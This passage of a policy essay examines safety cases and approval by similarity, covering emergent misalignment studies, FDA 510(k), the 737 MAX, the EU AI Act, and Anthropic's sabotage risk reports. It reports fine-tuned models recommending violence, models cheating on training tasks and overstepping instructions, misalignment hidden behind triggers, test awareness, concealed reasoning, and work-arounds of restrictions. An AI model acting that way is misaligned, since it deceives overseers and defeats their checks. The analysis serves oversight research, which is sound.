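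METR also said it would have been less confident in the report's overall conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It therefore relied partly on evidence about the product for a conclusion that the process argument was meant to help support.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment test how far a claim about training practices can extend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them, then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some answers recommended violence as a way to make quick money and others called for the eradication of humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of answers were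 misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On a broader set of 48 questions, the rate was about 6 per cent.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their finding that the effect did not arise in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flawed code in the educational dataset was much the same as in the original one, and the stated reason for the request made the difference. This is a problem for process certification, because a record stating that the developers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples would describe both models accurately, even though only one showed the effect.

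Anthropic uses a similar effect in its riskiest training environments. Through "inoculation prompting", it tells the model that exploiting a flaw in the task is acceptable there. This is meant to stop the model from learning a general habit of cheating.

Later studies found emergent misalignment in many other models and with other kinds of data, including bad medical and financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46.2 to 79.4 per cent, well above the original model's 56.3. But 24.2 per cent of its answers to the other questions were still misaligned,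 so a developer who rechecked only honesty would have thought the repair had fully worked.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, which narrow training strengthens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment that blocked a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. If developers could do this reliably in ordinary training, they would have a much better reason to expect good behaviour from every model they trained that way.

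Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find one that let a model learn the narrow task just as well with less harm to its wider behaviour, but found no strong example. They could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests that the result depends on the starting model as well as the training, so a fine-tuning procedure that was safe for one model might not be safe for its successor.

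Critics have concentrated on how researchers measure the effect. Domingues and colleagues review work showing that the reported rate changes with the questions, the answer format, the AI model that grades the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Some answers may also appear misaligned only because the model has become less competent. These are good reasons to distrust comparisons between rates from different studies, but they hardly explain a rise from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

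To deal with these problems, Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data and measured competence separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these showed almost no effect. Models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour often behaved badly in quite different ways, so that rate is a poor basis for declaring two models equivalent. The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the same training were repeated.

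None of this refutes Anthropic's claim, which is only about coherent goals, and on that point the experiments are fairly reassuring. The researchers chose harmful training data deliberately, and the comparison models suggest that ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts is harmless. The resulting misbehaviour also tends to be scattered and easy to notice. Anthropic saw the same in one of its own models, which had learned to cheat in training. It misbehaved in some settings but not others, with no sign of a single goal.

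They are much less reassuring about the assumption that similar training produces similar behaviour. A company may also include harmful training examples by accident. Anthropic identified cheating on training tasks as the most likely source of dangerous goals in the near future, and reported that Opus 4.6 was moderately more prone to overstepping its instructions in computer-use tasks. It later found computer-use environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. It may not have used those environments for Opus 4.6, but they show that a developer can follow its standard practices without knowing what those practices reward. The scan for power-seeking was not designed to find such faults.

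The obvious remedy is to check the finished model. Anthropic's report accepts this, describing alignment as "very sensitive to the details of finetuning" and calling for at least a partial new audit of nearly every newly fine-tuned model. Even that may not be enough, because Domingues and colleagues describe attempts to remove emergent misalignment that only hid it. The resulting models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger.

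A claim about "current standard practices" also depends on how precisely the developer defines them. If the definition covers only the general method, it includes both of the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, one of which recommended violence. If it also specifies the training data, rewards and starting model, it excludes the misaligned model, but it would also exclude most of the developer's future models.

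## Approval because a new system resembles an approved one

A regulator that doubts process certificates can avoid testing every product in full by accepting one system as a reference, asking the developer of a new system to show that the two are alike, and examining only the differences. This approach assumes that the reference is safe enough and that the new system is no worse in any way that matters.

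Problems often arise when each newly approved system becomes the reference for the next. Suppose the original scanner detects 95 per cent of cases, and a regulator accepts any new scanner whose detection rate is at most two percentage points below that of an approved one. After five approvals, the newest scanner could detect only 85 per cent of cases, even though each one met the rule. In general, if each approval allows a loss of δ, n approvals allow a loss of nδ. Statisticians who study drug trials call this "biocreep". The regulator could prevent it by comparing every new scanner with the original, which would limit the total loss to two points.

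Some changes are harder to assess because they accumulate over several approvals. One company might replace the scanner's camera, the next might replace its software, and a third might offer it for children. Each reviewer would examine one difference, and nobody would compare the last scanner with the first.

### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

Most moderate-risk medical devices that need review reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. The applicant must show that both have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the applicant must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this. The earliest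 predicates were devices already on sale in May 1976, when the law changed, and most had never had a safety review.

Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States take this route. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, reports on a study of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. The FDA had cleared 877 of them through 510(k) and 22 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device without a suitable predicate.

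Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the chain of earlier devices behind each AI device cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the AI devices traced back to first-generation devices that contained no AI. The AI's task also changed frequently along these chains, especially in radiology. A program that outlines an organ on a scan and one that looks for a tumour on the same scan fail in different ways, so a good record at one task is weak evidence about the other. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, which is mildly reassuring, but many of the devices were new, and a hospital may not recognise a missed diagnosis as a software fault.

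Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one such chain, behind DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial. Some earlier devices in the chain had gone out of use because they failed too often, and DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010 for the same reason.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) studied 510(k) devices that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious category, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 had at least one predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices without recalls to have such a predicate. This suggests that a predicate's recall is a useful warning sign, but it does not prove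 that the newer devices inherited a fault, because some manufacturers and some kinds of device may be more prone to recalls.

Defenders of the route reply that serious recalls are rare. Ralph Hall, a law professor whose study had industry funding, found that fewer than 0.5 per cent of 510(k) submissions from 2005 to 2009 had led to a Class I recall. He also found that many of these recalls came from problems that arose after a device went on sale, such as manufacturing errors, which no earlier review could have caught. The device industry adds that the FDA can demand clinical data when it needs them, and that patients benefit from getting small improvements quickly. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, recommended replacing the route because it compares devices without establishing that they are safe, but the FDA kept it.

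The two sets of figures are compatible. If about 0.5 per cent of devices have a serious recall, a 6.4-fold increase would raise the risk to about 3 per cent for a device with a recalled predicate. Most such devices would still never have a serious recall, but they would deserve closer review. Recall rates are also weak evidence about devices that perform poorly without failing obviously, such as an AI tool that misses a few more cancers than its predecessor.

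The law does little to stop faults from passing from predicates to new devices. It bars a device from serving as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. Most recalls are voluntary, so they do not trigger this bar. Even when a device can no longer serve as a predicate, clearances that relied on it remain valid unless the FDA acts against them separately. In draft guidance from September 2023, the FDA advised applicants to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

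### Change control plans

A manufacturer must apply for a new clearance if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets that threshold, so several small changes could add up without review. To limit this, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the last one it cleared rather than the version immediately before it.

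Developers who retrain an AI model every few months would need to apply very often. Since December 2022, American law has therefore let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol that sets out the data, the tests and the results each change must achieve;
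- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

A company that sells an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it on photographs from a new camera. The protocol could require at least 90 per cent sensitivity on test images from that camera. The company could release the retrained model without a new application if it met this requirement. The plan would not cover a model that fell short or one meant to screen for a different disease.

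The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. To guard against long chains, the law also lets other applicants use only the FDA-cleared version of the device as a predicate, without any later changes made under the plan.

Such a plan is stronger than an ordinary claim of similarity because the manufacturer commits to the pass mark before seeing the results. Its weak point is that the test set can be reused. If the manufacturer tries 20 retrained models on the same 500 images and releases the best one, that model's score will be partly due to luck, so the protocol should require fresh images or limit the number of attempts.

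### The changed product rule and the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation law lets a manufacturer modify a certified aircraft without certifying it again from scratch. Under the changed product rule, the modified aircraft should in principle meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies. But the manufacturer can follow older rules if the change is not "significant". It can also follow them for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect, or where newer rules would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The manufacturer has to justify using older rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides.

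The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. Among other exceptions, the agency let Boeing keep an older cockpit warning system instead of meeting a newer rule on how an aircraft should rank and display warnings.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a steep angle to the airflow and high acceleration, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration signal and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could then trigger a much larger movement repeatedly.

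Official investigations of the two crashes found that several assessments and assumptions had stayed in place although this change had undermined them.

| What Boeing kept | Why it was no longer a safe basis |
|---|---|
| A rating of unwanted activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic" | The software could now move the tail about four times as far, and repeatedly |
| The assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and use an existing emergency procedure | The faulty sensor set off other warnings at the same time, and the movement stopped and restarted |
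| Pilots' experience that pulling back on the control column stops the tail from pushing the nose down | MCAS bypassed that feature |
| A short computer course for pilots who already flew the 737 | Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual |

Because the failure was rated only "major", Boeing could rely on a single sensor and did not have to do the more detailed analysis that a worse rating would have required. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement in a simulator, but without the sensor failure that would cause the movement or the other warnings that came with it. According to the final report of a House of Representatives committee (2020), Boeing also had a contrary result from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic.

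The regulator had little chance to notice the mismatch, because key FAA certification engineers did not know how much MCAS had changed, as the transportation department's inspector general found. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, recommended revising the changed product rule so that engineers evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft. The danger came from one sensor, one piece of software, the cockpit warnings and the pilots' training acting together, so a list of changed parts would not have revealed it.

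Before the MAX crashes, Boeing enlarged a function it had already assessed and kept the old assessment. The crashes do not show that amended certificates are always worse than new ones, since the previous generation of the 737 also had an amended certificate and has a good safety record. A new certificate might not have prevented the accidents, because Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidance at the time. The MAX had the same regulator but a changed design, whereas the American aircraft bought for Britain in Fenn's example entered a new regulatory context.

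### The EU's reference models

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The Code reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

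A company makes this comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. To serve as a reference, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The company has enough information about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for other models only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
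3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions relative to that reference. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. Second, the model's scores on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference's, apart from negligible error and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse, and no other reason to think the risk has increased. The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information.

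*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models together, called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku after Anthropic's product names. If the company showed that Opus is safe and applied similar safeguards to Sonnet, it could use the comparison to argue that Sonnet is safe too. An assessment is easiest to reuse in this direction, because the fully tested model is the more capable one.

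Having a similar model substantially reduces the company's work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, the company does not have to bring in outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It can skip the public summary of its risk report and, if the model is similar for every identified risk, the six-monthly update. It must still run its own risk assessment and explain to the AI Office how the model meets each condition.

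There is a good argument for approving a system because it resembles an approved one. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and they would learn more from testing the most capable new model than from testing smaller models in the same family.

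The rules are weakest where they depend on the company's own view of what counts as similar. METR could dispute Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 only because it had seen confidential details. But the Code removes the requirement for outside evaluation when a company says that nothing important has changed. A much more capable model could also pass the test on scores if the benchmarks are saturated. The last test covers only "known" differences, so a company that looks less carefully will have fewer to account for, though the required safety margin should partly compensate.

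Models released before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment. This exception matters less each year for the most capable models, because a new model that clearly outscores a 2025 reference fails the benchmark test. It may still matter for cheaper models, which are only now reaching the abilities that the best models had in early 2025.

It is not entirely clear whether a similar model can itself become a reference. The Code requires a reference released since July 2025 to have completed the "full" assessment, and elsewhere describes parts of that assessment as waived or reduced for similar models. The most natural reading is that a similar model cannot serve as a reference until the company completes those parts. The AI Office should adopt this reading explicitly, because it would limit a chain of similar models to one step. Otherwise ten successive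 "minor increases in capabilities" could add up to a large one without any outside evaluation.

### When a modified model or system counts as new

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

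If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that a company above the limit has duties only for its modification. The limit applies only to outside companies. When the original developer continues to train its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much computation the developer uses. The Code still requires the developer to reassess the model before release if a deliberate change undermines the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

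Computation is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o recommend violence by training it on 6,000 examples. Suppose each example had 500 tokens (short pieces of text) and the model had 100 billion parameters, both invented figures. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning would need

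6 × 10¹¹ × 3,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about one two-millionth of the fixed limit. The company would not become a provider of a general-purpose model, even though its version behaved very differently from the one the original developer assessed. The limit reasonably spares small companies the full set of duties, but a company below it has no evidence that the original assessment still applies.

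The Act treats complete AI systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment or medical devices, more carefully. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider. General EU guidance on products lets the provider reuse tests and documents for aspects the change does not affect. As with American change control plans, changes to a learning system are not substantial modifications if the provider specified and assessed them beforehand.

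Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If it starts using the system to decide on promotions, feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system each year on recent applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups, or the supplier might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether these are substantial modifications depends largely on what the first assessment covered, so a provider has a reason to describe its plans broadly at the start, but a broad description is acceptable only if the tests cover everything it describes.

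A system can also become less safe when nobody has modified it. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be after the operation. The supplier of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate. The alarm system now receives scores with a different meaning and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system would probably count as substantially modified under the law. A contract between the two components that states the expected range and meaning of the scores as an assumption would at least show the hospital what to recheck.

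Schnurr points out that chatbots and other general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment for a particular purpose, so there is no approved version to compare a later one with. He wants the Commission to publish criteria and worked examples, as European authorities have for software in medical devices. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

### Dates of application

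The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

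In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment did not change the definition of substantial modification.

The EU AI Act exempts some systems because they resemble earlier ones. If a provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The first unit may never have been assessed under the Act, so later units can be exempt because they resemble a system that nobody has approved. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid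 significant design changes, including ones that would make the system safer.

### The burden of proof and later faults

Under all these schemes, the company that benefits from a finding of similarity does most of the work of showing it. The schemes differ in how much the regulator checks, and even more in what happens if the reference system turns out to be unsafe.

| Scheme | What counts as similar enough | Who makes the case | Effect of a later fault in the reference |
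|---|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) route | Same intended use, and no new kinds of safety question | The applicant, to the FDA before sale | Earlier clearances stand unless the FDA acts on each device |
| Changed product rule | No significant change, or an exception for certain parts | The manufacturer, to the FAA before approval | The FAA can order corrections to every aircraft design that shares the fault |
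| EU Code | No new risk scenario, higher scores or worrying known difference | The company, in its report to the AI Office | The company has six months to find another reference or do the omitted work |
| EU limit on computation | Modification uses no more than a third of the original computation | The company that modifies the model | None, because the limit only assigns duties |
| EU substantial modification rule | No unplanned change to compliance or purpose | The provider, or the company that makes the change | No automatic review of modified versions |

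Aviation has the most effective response to shared faults because the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive when a dangerous condition is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. Operators cannot legally fly those aircraft without complying. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the whole fleet. It returned to service in the United States in late 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event.

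Of these schemes, only the EU Code automatically reopens a decision because the reference it relied on has failed. But six months is a long time for a widely used model, and the company may keep its exemption by finding a different reference. Two other rules in the Code reduce the danger. A serious incident with a similar model can require the company to update its risk report, and a company that no longer considers a risk acceptable must reduce it, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, without waiting for the six months to end.

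Reopening approvals also requires a record of which approvals depend on which reference. The FDA publishes the predicates of most cleared devices, which let Muehlematter and colleagues trace whole families of them. Under the EU Code, the company names its reference model in a confidential report and does not have to publish even a summary. If a reference model proved dangerous, the AI Office could look up which other models had relied on it, but users of those models and outside researchers might not be able to.

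## Stating in advance which successor models an argument covers

A company that seeks approval for a new system because it resembles an approved one usually compares the two after building the new system, when it has a lot to lose from an unfavorable result. Whoever writes a safety case can settle part of the question earlier by including scope conditions, which state when the argument will also cover a later system. If Ariane 4's engineers had written that their software was fit only for rockets whose horizontal bias stays below 32,767, Ariane 5's engineers would have had a number to check before reusing the software.

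### Defeaters and indicators

To write scope conditions, an author first needs a list of ways the argument could fail. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask authors to search for these possible failures, called defeaters, and record them in the safety case. The author can refute a defeater with evidence, change the argument to avoid it, or keep it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The case is ready when its authors believe that no credible new information would change the decision. How reliable that belief is depends on how thoroughly they searched. Recording the refuted defeaters lets a reviewer see what the authors considered and notice what they missed.

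Some defeaters that are false for today's system could come true for a later one. An audit of a language model, for example, may work only because the model can't plan a deception without writing the plan down where auditors can read it. The matching scope condition excludes any model that can. If D₁ to Dₙ are all the excluded circumstances, the argument covers a new model M when

not D₁(M) and not D₂(M) and … and not Dₙ(M)

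A list of disqualifying differences covers every other new model by default, including one that differs in a way nobody thought of. Authors can guard against this by also requiring fresh evidence, such as a short audit of each new model, however similar it seems.

Somebody also has to notice when a condition stops holding. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software that keeps a safety case linked to the current state of the system. The proposal uses the safety performance indicator from UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to review that claim and whatever depends on it.

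Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a safety case template for cyberattacks. In the invented example of models A and B, a developer could attach an indicator to the claim that non-experts using the model solve no more flaw-finding tasks than apprentices, who solve 40. If the threshold were set at 35, a review would start before the claim became false. The indicator can't show whether the top claim still holds, and indicators can't be used for claims that nobody knows how to measure.

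### Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) included scope conditions in a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company focused on Claude Opus 4 because it had studied that model especially closely, so Opus 4 serves as a demonstrator for later models. Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would require such a report.

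Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave four main reasons:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, and could not reliably hide its reasoning on them.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.
- It was fairly similar to earlier models that the company knew better.
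- Monitoring and security limited what it could do.

Anthropic warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these four reasons became much weaker. The model's low scores on tests of covert behaviour supported the first reason, although Anthropic was not highly confident that the tests had brought out the model's full ability. Anthropic then applied all four reasons to nine pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning a future model's training data. The reasons were strongly reassuring about plans that need long, careful concealment, but less so about single acts such as leaking documents.

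Anthropic planned for transfer from the start. It left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use, since a successor would have no such record when it was released. It also listed 13 claims that a later model or event could invalidate, and gave examples of what would cast doubt on each one unless further investigation resolved the matter. The table below lists eight of these claims, with Anthropic's findings for the next model, Opus 4.1.

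| Claim the argument needs | Example of what would undermine it | Finding for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every widely used model has had an audit and a capability assessment | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use, even inside the company | Lighter audit completed before release |
| Anthropic knows of no further dangerous goals | A new audit has worrying results | No major new concern |
| The audit would find dangerous goals in a model no more capable than Opus 4 | A study shows that such a model can get past every method | No new reason for doubt |
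| The model has no new abilities that defeat the audit | Its reasoning improves on Opus 4's by at least three months of early-2025 frontier progress, or much more of it happens outside readable text | Moderate gain in ability, similar reasoning mechanism |
| The model is not far weaker than its training would suggest | Its ability at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning, then declines without a clear explanation | Performance as expected |
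| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of it in a risky setting | Same informal oversight |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all of one function, and no expert reviews it closely | No change |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times the reinforcement-learning episodes, or pretraining gains worth five times the computation | Moderate improvement, some details redacted |

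The other five claims concern the capability tests, software backdoors, theft of the model's weights, and heavy use of Claude by governments or rival developers. Some of these could stop being true without any change to a model. If a major government began to rely heavily on a language model for important decisions, the argument would need review even for Opus 4.

The audit requirement exempts only very small patches to models that Anthropic has already evaluated. A patch must use less than 5 per cent of the model's fine-tuning computation, and Anthropic must not expect it to change the model's alignment. The 5 per cent limit alone would offer little protection, because the fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o recommend violence probably used far less. Protection therefore depends on Anthropic's expectation, and few people would have predicted the GPT-4o result.

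The two numerical limits on progress have different starting points. Anthropic measures the three months of progress from Opus 4, but the fivefold increase from the last covered model in significant use. Two successive fourfold increases would therefore each stay within the second limit, although together they make a sixteenfold increase. The three-month limit should stop such a chain if the additional training improves reasoning. Comparing every successor with the original keeps individually permitted changes from accumulating unchecked, as it does when a regulator approves a series of scanners.

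If an argument covers only three months of progress, a developer that releases models every few months could seldom use it for more than a release or two. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November 2026, they grow by nearly 80 per cent in three months.

### Why Opus 4.1 qualified and two later models did not

Because of how it had built Opus 4.1, Anthropic expected the model to behave much like Opus 4 and considered a lighter audit sufficient. The audit found no greater cause for concern. Anthropic then went through all 13 claims and answered for several that the release changed nothing, which is reasonable for a claim about the security of the company's servers. For the claim about gradual progress, it published little more than the word "moderate".

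Anthropic had also released its newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, before it finalised the report in October 2025, and it decided that the argument covered neither. It cited Sonnet 4.5's additional abilities and both models' greater awareness of being tested. Covering them would have required at least minor revisions.

Haiku 4.5 is the more instructive case because it is a small model and Anthropic did not give its abilities as a reason for excluding it. A condition based only on ability or computation might have included it. Several of the 13 claims depend on a working audit, but none mentions awareness of testing. Anthropic's staff had to recognise from the new evidence that the audit might be less reliable, so the list of claims alone would probably not have been enough to exclude the model.

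A safer model can also fall outside the scope. Anthropic considered Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 an advance on Opus 4 in the use of alignment training. Their exclusion meant only that Anthropic needed a new or revised argument for them.

### METR's assessment of the pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, that the argument covered Opus 4.1, and that the risk would be low for any other model within the stated scope. METR had raised six significant and 17 minor issues with an earlier draft. Three significant and nine minor issues remained, but none was serious enough to change the conclusion.

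One disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not conceal a dangerous motive across many settings without planning this in its written reasoning. METR thought concealment might instead be a habit learned in training, which would need no written plan. For similar reasons, METR thought the model might recognise tests without mentioning it, and that Anthropic was therefore too confident in its audit. METR still considered serious trouble unlikely, because of experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Newer models are more capable, so the same objection would be stronger if Anthropic's argument were applied to them.

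The review also uncovered a weakness in the argument that Anthropic had missed. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

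METR had less success in checking how similar the models were. Anthropic gave it estimates of the increase in effective compute (the computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms), but METR could not verify them directly. It was also able to interview only one employee about the company's answers, though it found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. Its agreement about Opus 4.1 therefore depends partly on confidential information that neither it nor the public could fully check.

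### How the rating moved from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic no longer organises its main assessments around a single release. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models used only internally, and the company expects to publish such a report every three to six months. These reports can cover a powerful model that is never released to the public. They still need a main example, which in February was Claude Opus 4.6, and they treat other models more briefly.

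The February argument put the pilot's evidence in a different order of importance. The pilot opened with the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks and left most of the comparison with earlier models to an appendix. In February, experience with earlier models became part of the opening claim, and limits on the model's reasoning and agentic abilities moved to the end. By then, Opus 4.6 was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a human specialist hours. Anthropic kept the alignment audit, the monitoring and the rating of "very low but not negligible".

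Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a model that could do many tasks lasting hours or days. The company now divided the question into whether a model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, although the model sometimes took worrying actions to get round obstacles. Monitoring had improved, but the model was also better at working around restrictions and had more independence. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

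In August 2026 Anthropic changed the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change was partly a matter of judgement. The August report also covered Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so a safety case written only for public releases would have left it out.

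| Assessment | Main models | What changed in the argument | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4 | Limited ability came first, with explicit scope conditions | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Whole-company scope, with earlier models in the opening claim | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Separate estimates for attempts and success, with less weight on earlier models | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
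| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Eight claims, with earlier models as one of four reasons for the third | Low |

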